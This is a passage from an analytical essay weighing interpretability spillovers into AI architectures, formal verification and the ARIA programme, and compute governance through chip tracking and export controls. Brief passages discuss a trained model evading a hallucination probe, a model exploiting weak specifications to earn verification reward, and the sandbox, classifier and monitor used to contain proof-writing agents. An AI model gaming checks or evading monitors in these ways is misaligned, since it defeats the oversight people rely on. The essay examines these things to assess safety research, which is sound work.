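where *xₜ* is the current input and *gₜ*, which the model calculates from that input, lies between 0 and 1. When the token is a filler such as "um", *gₜ* can be close to 0, which leaves the memory almost unchanged. When *gₜ* is close to 1, the new input replaces what was there.

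Induction was one of the two tasks Gu and Dao used to motivate this change. They trained a small Mamba model on induction sequences of 256 tokens, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. No other design in the comparison worked on sequences more than twice the training length, though memory limits prevented Gu and Dao from testing attention beyond 16,384 tokens. On ordinary language tasks, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters did as well as transformers twice its size.

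### How much credit interpretability deserves

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues write that research into the mechanisms of language models informed the design of H3 and their choice of tests. They also name linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less compute, and older recurrent networks as inspiration. Poli and colleagues describe their own design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Interpretability research influenced Mamba less directly. Gu and Dao built on the H3 design and used the induction task, but their other motivating task came from an older copying test. They also prove that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of their method.

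Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford group behind much of this work, doesn't mention interpretability in its account of the research. It credits associative recall with showing what language models need, and Gated State Spaces with inspiring H3. The group had already spent about two years trying to make models handle longer texts, so it would probably have kept looking for the weakness in state space models even if nobody had discovered induction heads.

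The associative recall test would also have exposed the problem without the induction test, because both older designs fell short of attention on it. Fu and colleagues trace the recall test to a 2016 paper, several years before the work on induction heads. The problem was much starker on the induction test, where Gated State Spaces did little better than guessing.

H3's results allow a rough check on how much the redesign added. Gated State Spaces does badly on both tests without attention, but with two attention layers it scored 19.8, compared with 20.6 for the transformer and 19.6 for the H3 hybrid (lower is better). So about four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer was available without H3. When neither design has attention layers, H3 beats Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points, so the redesign mattered most to people who wanted to eliminate attention, as the designers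 of Hyena and Mamba did. These figures come from small models, and the 0.2 gap between the two hybrids could be chance.

A general reason to expect this kind of spillover is that once researchers have described what a compute-intensive component does, engineers know what a more efficient replacement has to do. Researchers studying induction heads could not have predicted H3 in particular, but they could have asked who was trying to replace attention and what those people would learn from an account of its main function.

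### Whether the designs reached the strongest models

Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, so some safety researchers dismissed H3. Mamba was harder to dismiss because it performed about as well as a strong transformer design at every size its developers compared, up to 1.3 billion parameters, though the leading models are far larger.

A model with a fixed-size memory also can't exactly copy a passage that is too long to fit in that memory, however well the model is trained. A transformer avoids this problem because it can look back at the original passage. Later designs such as StripedHyena and Griffin therefore combine recurrent or convolutional layers with some attention. The leading companies don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models draw on this research.

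Long texts also became practical with ordinary attention. Members of Hazy Research developed FlashAttention, which computes attention more efficiently, and the group reported in 2023 that FlashAttention had made texts of 32,000 tokens possible and that several large companies were using it. The easier it is to handle long texts this way, the less a company gains by replacing attention.

If companies did switch to designs like Mamba, they might also lose some of the benefit of existing interpretability research, because researchers developed most of their tools for transformers. Some tools have transferred to these models, with varying success, but Barez and colleagues note that earlier work has not settled how models such as Mamba store and update information in their memories. A spillover of this kind could bring dangerous capabilities forward and delay the tools for inspecting them.

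### The debate about publishing

H3 gave AI safety researchers a real case to argue over. In 2023 they debated online whether to publish interpretability research at all.

Those who favoured restraint expected most interpretability findings to help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities research is easier and employs more people. They pointed out that several papers had used findings about transformers to try to improve performance, but hardly any had used them to create new alignment methods. They wanted researchers to focus on narrow questions with an obvious safety use, such as how a model represents its values, and to share the most powerful general findings only with trusted safety teams.

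One reply was that the difference in difficulty supports the opposite conclusion. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, but a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be extremely valuable. Broad research may also uncover unforeseen dangers that narrow projects would miss. Supporters of publication thought that secrecy would harm a young field and that drawing people away from capabilities work would itself be a benefit.

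The two sides also disagree about what the record shows. Earlier papers had credited interpretability for improvements that never reached the best models, which suggested that the danger was small. But if lasting successes are rare, a few dozen failures are very little evidence of how much harm one success might do. One researcher had thought these ideas extremely unlikely to improve the leading models. After Mamba appeared in December 2023, the researcher considered the argument from past failures much weaker, but still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit for Mamba.

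Barez and colleagues support open research because it lets outsiders check results and find failures. They would make an exception for detailed accounts of a deployed model's weaknesses, which could help attackers. That exception would not have applied to the work on induction heads, which described a harmless ability that transformers share.

### Using interpretability to shape training

H3's designers used interpretability research to choose a better architecture. A newer approach applies interpretability tools during training. Goodfire calls its version "intentional design" and explains it with the example of a model that learns from arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. The company uses a sparse autoencoder to break each training adjustment into labelled parts, so that a developer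 could keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Simply deleting the unwanted part fails because the model learns the same habit another way, but the company says other algorithms avoid this problem.

Its main early result concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. A probe can learn to detect them, and a developer could then train the model until the probe no longer detects any. The standard objection is that the model may learn to evade the probe and keep hallucinating, so the developer could no longer rely on the probe to detect hallucinations.

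Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail in this way. In its own version, the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, and its verdicts are used to reward the model being trained. That model can change what it writes, but it can't rearrange the frozen copy's activations to mislead the probe. The company reports that the method worked well for removing hallucinations, that it kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's activations. Its statement doesn't include figures for how many hallucinations remained. A model could also learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise as false, and this danger should grow as the trained model becomes more capable than the copy.

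Training with these tools also conflicts with a plan, discussed in Amodei's essay, to keep interpretability as an independent test of the finished model. Goodfire suggests using cheap tools for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. Suppose a model has 100 hidden faults, and training removes the 90 that the training tool can detect. A testing tool that also finds 90 per cent of faults should find nine of the remaining ten if its blind spots are unrelated to the training tool's, but it will find none if they are the same. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent ideas, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

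Better performance is one of the aims of this approach. Goodfire hopes models will learn much more from a written comment than from a single score, and expects a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more benefit from the same computing power. The company says it isn't trying to build a self-improving superintelligence and wants to speed up alignment methods because others are racing ahead. But a developer who only wants better arithmetic could also use the technique that keeps the arithmetic and rejects the pirate talk.

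Researchers can also build models that are easier to understand from the start. Barez and colleagues describe transformers in which more than 99 per cent of the connections can be set to zero, leaving small circuits that researchers can trace. These models perform worse than ordinary ones of similar size and take much more computing power to train. Larger versions lose less performance, but researchers have not yet kept them easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of active connections. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The weaker performance and greater computing needs give companies little reason to use this research to speed up capabilities, but also little reason to adopt it for safety.

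### How many months the designs could have saved

The papers show that interpretability influenced H3 and Hyena, and through them Mamba. To estimate how much that influence sped up AI progress, an analyst needs to know how much the designs helped the strongest models and how soon somebody would have found them anyway. Neither figure exists, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale.

Suppose that the leading companies had adopted Hyena and got the same 20 per cent saving in training. Their computing power would then have gone 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far. In Gan's simulation, a lab's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, the saving is worth

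6 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 1.9 months

of growth. On McAleese's guess of one percentage point of risk a year, losing 1.9 months would add about 0.16 points. This treats the whole saving as the result of interpretability and assumes that nobody else would have found it. If another team would have reached the same design a year later, the companies would have been ahead only for that year. Dangerous AI that arrived after the year was over would come hardly any sooner, unless the early lead had also attracted more investment. If the strongest models never used the design, the speed-up would be close to zero.

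The true figure could also be higher than 1.9 months. Mamba's fivefold advantage in generating text might be worth more than Hyena's saving in training, especially for models that write out long chains of reasoning. The calculation also covers only one line of research, which is known because the researchers published their designs and named their influences. A company that used interpretability to improve a secret model would leave no such record.

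Tools that shape training should be easier to assess, because a developer could train the same model with and without the tool and measure *γ*, the gain in capability from a safety method. Goodfire already wants to judge its tools by whether they make training produce the desired results, so it could run this comparison as part of its normal work and publish the gain in capability alongside the fall in hallucinations.

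## Formal verification: machine-checked proofs

Formal verification offers a way to use an AI model's work without first finding out whether the model deserves trust, which is what interpretability researchers try to do. The work must come with a mathematical proof that a simple program can check. Supporters hoped to have the tools ready before very capable AI arrived. Instead, AI became good enough to write the proofs itself, and in 2026 it finished some proofs in weeks that mathematicians had expected to take years.

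### What a proof checker does

Programmers usually test software by running it on some inputs and checking the results, which leaves other inputs untested. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input.

Take a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers that are zero or more:

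larger(*a*, *b*) = *b* if *a* ≤ *b*, and *a* otherwise

The specification could require that the result is at least *a*, that it is at least *b*, and that it equals one of them. The proof covers infinitely many inputs with two cases. If *a* ≤ *b*, the program returns *b*, which meets all three requirements. If *a* > *b*, the program returns *a*, which also meets them.

Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms or from something already proved. A small core program called the kernel does the checking, so users have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) points out that a person then only has to check that the formal statement says what they meant, which is far easier than checking a long proof. But a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no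 proof. If the specification above left out its third requirement, a program that returned *a* + *b* would also satisfy it, and Lean would accept a proof that it did.

For decades, formal verification took more expert labour than most organisations could supply. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code, and that large ones took experts years. Engineers therefore reserved formal verification for critical components such as compilers, cryptography and operating system kernels.

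### The case for having the tools first

A simple program can check a proof even if finding it took great ingenuity. People could let a powerful AI search for proofs and reject any code or plan that lacks a valid one. According to this sequencing argument, the languages, checkers and specifications must be in use before AI becomes capable enough for its unverified work to be dangerous.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues developed this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings behave, in as much detail as the task requires. A safety specification states a property that the AI must satisfy. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification, given the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof, but the proposal also allows weaker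 ones.

The main objection is that the difficult part is specifying safety in the real world. Suppose a town loses power only if both of its supply lines fail, and each line fails on one day in 1,000. If the world model treats the failures as independent, a verifier can prove that the town loses power on only one day in a million. But if the model leaves out storms that bring down both lines on one day in 10,000, blackouts will be about 100 times as common as the proof implies, even though the proof contains no mistake.

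Supporters reply that a world model should err on the side of caution, experts should audit it, and a monitor should compare it with incoming data while the system runs. These precautions help most when somebody already suspects what the model might be missing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, sets criteria for early trials that favour systems scientists already understand well and can in principle predict. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but it leaves out some of the things people fear most from advanced AI, such as large-scale manipulation.

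Even in pure mathematics, writing the formal statement of a theorem can be slow. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that used Lean to check a recent result, where a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key theorem.

### ARIA's attempt to change the order

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned three strands of work: building tools for writing world models and checking proofs, training AI to use them, and testing the results in settings such as electricity grids. The aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another AI act only within limits the gatekeeper can verify.

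Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade rival developers to use very capable AI only inside such systems until the world could defend itself against rogue AI. His thesis models this as a game between two players. A player who takes the safe route gets only a fraction *α₀* of unrestricted AI's economic value for *T* years, and the full value afterwards. With future income discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, so that *γ* = 1/1.0533, the share of value the player keeps is

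*α* = *α₀*(1 − *γ*^*T*) + *γ*^*T*

The table applies this to the thesis's estimates.

| View of the safe route | Years of restriction (*T*) | Share of value during those years (*α₀*) | Share of value kept overall (*α*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would be true after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

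With the 2024 beliefs, neither player in the model wants to cooperate. With the beliefs in the other two rows, each is willing to take the safe route if the other does. Most of the difference comes from the shorter wait. Doubling the share from 3 to 6 per cent over 30 years would raise *α* by only about two percentage points. The plan therefore depended on speed and on reaching an agreement before unrestricted AI became normal.

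In the thesis, Dalrymple also warned of one spillover, that success in the AI training strand would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. He therefore wanted that work done in secret, but the modelling and proof tools made public. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences contains no comparable warning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the training strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of trials in physical systems. According to the programme's web page,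 *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

Nora Ammann then took over as director and published a revised thesis in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million meant for AI training into the proof tools. It also gave up on quick international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient. Its first target is cybersecurity, where the approach has a good precedent. In an earlier American military programme, skilled attackers failed to defeat verified software on real machines, including a helicopter.

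The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its tools. Its sequencing plan failed less than two years after Dalrymple published the first version, because its forecast of AI progress was wrong. Cancelling the training strand was sensible, because the strand would no longer have made the technology arrive much sooner than it would have anyway. ARIA changed course before anyone had tried a gatekeeper on a large scale, so we can't tell from this episode whether gatekeepers would have worked.

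### The checker as a teacher

A proof checker can also help train AI by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike the reward models used in RLHF, Lean definitively accepts or rejects every attempted proof, without taking any human time. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned partly this way, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Tan tried the same approach on software, using Dafny, a language in which programmers attach specifications to code and an automatic solver checks them. On the first set of tasks, the verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. A weak specification for finding the larger of two numbers, for example, could accept a program that returns *a* + *b*. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work after reading the verifier's messages.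 On the remaining tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, a real improvement but much smaller than the first result suggested. Training with a proof checker is therefore reliable only when the specifications are good, and getting good specifications is also the main difficulty with guaranteed safe AI.

There is little evidence that training on proof tasks improves a model's general ability. Tan measured only how well models write verified programs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that writing Lean seems to help its Claude models prove new results, because they use partial proofs to check their ideas. That is a benefit of using Lean as a tool rather than of training on it. Training on logic problems has improved models' mathematics, but that doesn't show a wider benefit either. Companies could test for one by comparing two copies of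 a model, one trained with proof tasks and one without, but they have little reason to publish the result.

ARIA is encouraging this use of its tools. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that AI companies were eager for hard new training tasks and that the agency would release its toolkit openly so they could "advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a win-win, since models better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. He didn't discuss whether better formal reasoning might also bring dangerous capabilities forward. The toolkit may add little, because companies can already train on Lean and its large public library of proofs, Mathlib. Still, the programme had planned to keep its own AI training secret and ended up offering training material to every AI company.

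### How AI made proofs cheap

The largest effect so far has been in the other direction, with more capable AI advancing verification. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean. The agents ran on a general-purpose model, and one researcher gave occasional high-level directions. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician already had a five-year grant to do the same job.

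In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. This was about nine times as fast as the first attempt, but the second team had far more agents and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt. The amount of text the models generated, which is a better guide to cost, fell by two-thirds.

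Longer proofs followed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Han's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), a Chinese news report of 3 September, said that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to check four theorems that lead up to the classification. One of the researchers said that checking the complete classification was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that it had finished the task, after engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days.

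| What was checked | Who wrote the formal proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification | 15 people | 6 years |
| Feit–Thompson and three further theorems | AI workflow from the Tsinghua-led team | 7 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of AI agents | 11 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, with 47 lemmas supplied | 1,000 AI agents | 28.7 hours |
| The whole classification | Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days |

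The saving in money is smaller than the saving in time. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* discusses OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, which took 17 hours to check in Lean. An old rule of thumb allowed 40 hours of human work for each page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours, and concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours were running time on a great many computers, not human work. One reader estimated the computing bill at $1 million to $2 million, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that estimate, the cost fell by a factor of about 13. Either way, the method is now practical for jobs that nobody would have paid people to do.

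### Mathematics first, security later

The most impressive results are in mathematics, partly because the specifications already exist. Mathlib contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved that statement. No such specification exists for a hospital's software or a company's network. AI also has far more checked mathematics than verified code to learn from. AI agents did poorly in Tan's early tests on proof tasks from a real cryptography library, though stronger models have come out since.

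Verification protects some ordinary software. Amazon has verified Cedar, a language for controlling who may do what in a computer system, and the major web browsers contain verified cryptographic code. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity should produce more verified software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. Verifying software like this makes society harder to attack, including by criminals who use AI.

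Formal verification does much less to control the AI itself. Anthropic relied on safeguards other than proofs to contain the 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof. It kept each agent in a sandbox without internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit, and had a monitor review the agents' actions. Engineers could try to prove that a sandbox has no way out, which is probably more realistic than proving that the model inside is well behaved. Some people who work on proof tools for AI security warn that investment in the field won't produce such applications by default, because investors mainly want mathematics or better commercial software.

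### What still has to come first

In the original argument, verification was a single tool that had to arrive before very capable AI. But the parts of verification depend on AI to different degrees. Proof checkers, the part people have to trust, came before capable AI, but writing proofs could hardly have become easy without it. This is a case of technology coupling in which much of the protective technology came from the dangerous one. Dalrymple already assumed in the first plan that AI at or near human level would help write the world models.

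The coupling doesn't guarantee that protection arrives in time. By May 2026, as Tan notes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. The run that proved Fermat's Last Theorem began in August. An AI that can write long proofs may therefore also be able to break into unverified systems, and attackers don't need to wait for a specification. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030, which matters because ARIA expects AI to help write the specifications too. As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes or sabotage are most likely to survive in the specifications and assumptions, so people need good ways to audit them.

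This makes better methods of finding proofs less worthwhile for a funder to bring forward. AI companies will develop them anyway, so *a* is small in the condition *ag* > *bh*, while any help the methods give to training more capable models still adds to *b*. Specifications, auditing methods and rules that require proofs are less likely to appear without a funder's help. If a firewall's specification takes 12 months and AI has cut its proof from 24 months to one, halving the proof time again would bring the firewall forward by two weeks, while starting the specification six months sooner would bring it forward by six months.

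## Compute governance: controlling the hardware for AI

Compute governance is an attempt to control AI through the computing power, or compute, it needs. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and chips are much easier to count than ideas and algorithms.

Hardware progress can help or hinder compute governance. Faster chips let more people build powerful AI sooner, while better ways to track chips and check their use would let governments enforce a limit on the computing power used for AI. Better algorithms weaken any such limit because developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability.

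### Bostrom's case against faster chips

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad, partly because AI would arrive sooner and partly because plentiful hardware lets developers build a powerful system by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. More hardware would also increase hardware overhang, leaving people less time to respond during the transition and making it harder to limit how much computing power an AI could obtain. The one advantage Bostrom saw in a sudden leap was that a single group would be more likely to end up in the lead.

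The same post records two objections from Kenzi Amodei. Bostrom's view depends on the state risk of waiting being low, which Amodei saw reason to doubt. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation must be very hard. If that step is still ahead, humanity probably faces a large danger. An AI that took over and expanded through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did so, so the danger is more likely to be something else, perhaps something that comes before AI.

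Readers replied that an AI could destroy its makers without expanding, and that the hard step, such as the origin of cellular life, may be in the past. The argument also doesn't identify the danger, so nobody can check whether earlier AI would help against it.

Amodei also objected that cheap hardware has benefits. It made the internet possible, which helped people worried about AI find one another. Bostrom thought existing hardware was already good enough for most such purposes. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. This is a fair warning about computers in general, but it applies less to the chips in AI data centres, which few people need to communicate.

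### What a limit on training would require

To limit training, a government has to know where the chips are and what they are doing, and decide how much computation to allow.

A register of sales can show who bought each chip but not where it went next. One proposed remedy is for a trusted server to send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the key.

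Inspectors could check what chips are doing by requiring that the chips keep signed records of their work. A developer would declare each training run, and the inspectors would repeat a random sample of its steps to see whether the results matched. The inspectors would also need ways to protect the developer's trade secrets and find undeclared chips.

A training threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which special rules apply. The number of operations in a training run is

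chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 H100s for the same period.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that current US export controls rely on enforcement abilities that nobody has built into them. Officials would need to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect chips that reach banned buyers through other countries, and stop those buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

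These tools have to exist before an agreement depends on them, because no country will stop training unless it can see that its rivals have stopped too. Verification will take time to cover most of the world's computing power, because old chips lack these tools. If every new chip from today could verify its own use, unverifiable chips would still supply 6 per cent of the total after two years if computing power grew fourfold a year, and about half if it grew 1.4-fold. Even the smaller share could be dangerous, because a million old H100s could carry out about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

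Audits of AI companies could start sooner because they need no new chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every job its chips run and let an independent auditor check the published totals. Regulators could then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In a newsletter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by AI by about a year. But they don't think the basic audit is strong enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's computing power, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent.

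### How large the jump after a pause would be

Bostrom's worry about overhang applies to any pause during which hardware keeps improving. Let *h* be the factor by which available computing power grows each year of the pause, and *a* the factor by which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Their product, *ha*, is the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If nobody may train a stronger model for *T* years, the jump when the pause ends can be as large as

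(*ha*)^*T*

Let *g* be the yearly growth in effective compute without a pause. For any system that is still out of reach when the pause ends, the delay in years is

*T*(1 − ln(*ha*)/ln *g*)

The table uses *g* = 24, the product of fourfold growth in computing power and sixfold growth in efficiency. Gan assumes fourfold growth for a leading lab, which buys more chips as well as better ones. Sixfold is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The lower rates come from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the computation needed to match an early image classifier fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times a year, while Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient, or about 1.4 times a year.

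| Growth in computing power during the pause (*h*) | Growth in efficiency during the pause (*a*) | Jump after one year | Jump after two years | Delay gained per year of pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 (no progress) | 1.4× | 2× | 10.7 months |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4× | 6× | 8.7 months |
| 1.4 | 6 | 8.4× | 71× | 4.0 months |
| 4 | 1 (no progress) | 4× | 16× | 6.8 months |
| 4 | 1.7 | 6.8× | 46× | 4.8 months |
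| 4 | 6 | 24× | 576× | None |

In the bottom row, developers catch up as soon as the pause ends, so the world gains no time and loses the chance to study the systems in between. The top row is close to what supporters of a pause hope for. A real pause would probably slow algorithmic research, which relies on training experiments, but it might slow chip purchases less, because customers would still want to run existing models.

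A long pause can delay dangerous AI even if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose dangerous AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which would take 2.2 years to reach at 24-fold annual growth. A three-year pause would delay it by about ten months. But when the pause ends, developers can use nearly 14,000 times today's effective compute, 14 times what dangerous AI needs. The pause is worthwhile only if ten more months of preparation are worth more than the experience that gradually improving models would have provided. In Gan's simulation, a quick catch-up slightly lowers the risk, but this result would not hold if safety researchers needed a slower catch-up to learn from the dangerous models.

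Governments could avoid the sudden jump at the end of a pause by raising the limit on effective compute gradually. If the limit rises 24-fold a year once the pause ends, a one-year pause produces a full year's delay. But anyone who ignored the limit could use the idle chips to get far ahead. This makes cheating more tempting, so a gradual exit needs better verification than an abrupt one.

A limit on raw operations works differently, because capabilities keep rising under it. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations will achieve as much in two years as a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ does today. If the limit then ends, the remaining jump comes only from the 16-fold increase in computing power, instead of the 576-fold increase from computing power and efficiency combined.

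### US export controls on chips to China

The United States designed its chip export controls, the largest test of hardware control so far, mainly to protect national security rather than to make AI safer. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the October 2022 rules were meant to deny China high-end chips for AI and supercomputing, and to stop it from making its own chips or the equipment to produce them. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

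Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power still ended up in China, which is about a million chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. Chinese companies also got roughly 30 per cent of their computing power by renting it in other countries, according to an estimate reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department barred data centres abroad from selling Chinese clients significant computing power without a licence.

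That rule had effects within days. Tencent said it could take longer to develop a future version of its AI model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These are good reasons to think that the controls constrain Chinese developers, though the companies' warnings don't establish how much delay the controls cause.

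Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The lenient policy lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large US cloud companies. The strict policy enforces controls on rental and smuggling, and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip-making expands slowly | Gap in 2030 if it expands quickly |
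|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict | 12× | 17× | 5× |

The strict policy's benefit in 2030 depends on whether it causes Chinese chip-making to expand. If production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave a larger gap. But if strict controls lead to fast growth and lenient ones to slow growth, the gap is fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, which may matter more if very powerful AI is close.

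Rhodium Group finds that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6 to 12. If both countries know the same algorithms and effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a doubling amounts to only about 2.6 months of progress. It could amount to more if Chinese researchers need scarce chips to discover good algorithms.

Supporters of strict controls say such a lead could make AI safer, because the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China, but Rhodium Group's figures show that he could be right by 2030.

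### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chip-making

Chinese companies have turned towards domestic chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic suppliers would have 50 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2026. The export controls gave buyers a reason to switch. Blanding and Wen (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* that restricting a technology can spur the breakthroughs that the sanctions aim to stop.

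But China was already trying to make more of its own chips. Its capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and most of that period came before the 2022 rules. Beijing also restricts imports itself. Kok and colleagues cite a report that it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. So some of the switch would have happened anyway.

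Demand for Chinese chips also doesn't guarantee supply. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026) reports that Chinese chip companies pay several times the international price for advanced memory on grey markets. The rules on chips push customers towards Chinese suppliers, while the rules on equipment and memory make it harder for those suppliers to grow.

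Patent studies disagree about the wider effect on innovation. Some researchers find that Chinese companies produced fewer and weaker patents after the US government put them on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Others find that blacklisted companies and their Chinese suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents. The list covers many industries and began long before the AI chip rules, so neither result measures the effect of those rules. The evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips is much stronger than the evidence that they made better Chinese chips arrive sooner.

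Export controls could also make a future agreement harder to verify if they lead China to build a larger chip industry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this as a possible side effect, since the United States couldn't require verification features in chips that China designs and makes. The controls may also have encouraged secrecy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners may be revealing less about their systems to avoid American scrutiny. Its database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing power, so an inspector who started from public information would still have to find most of the country's chips.

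### Whether scarcity led to more efficient training

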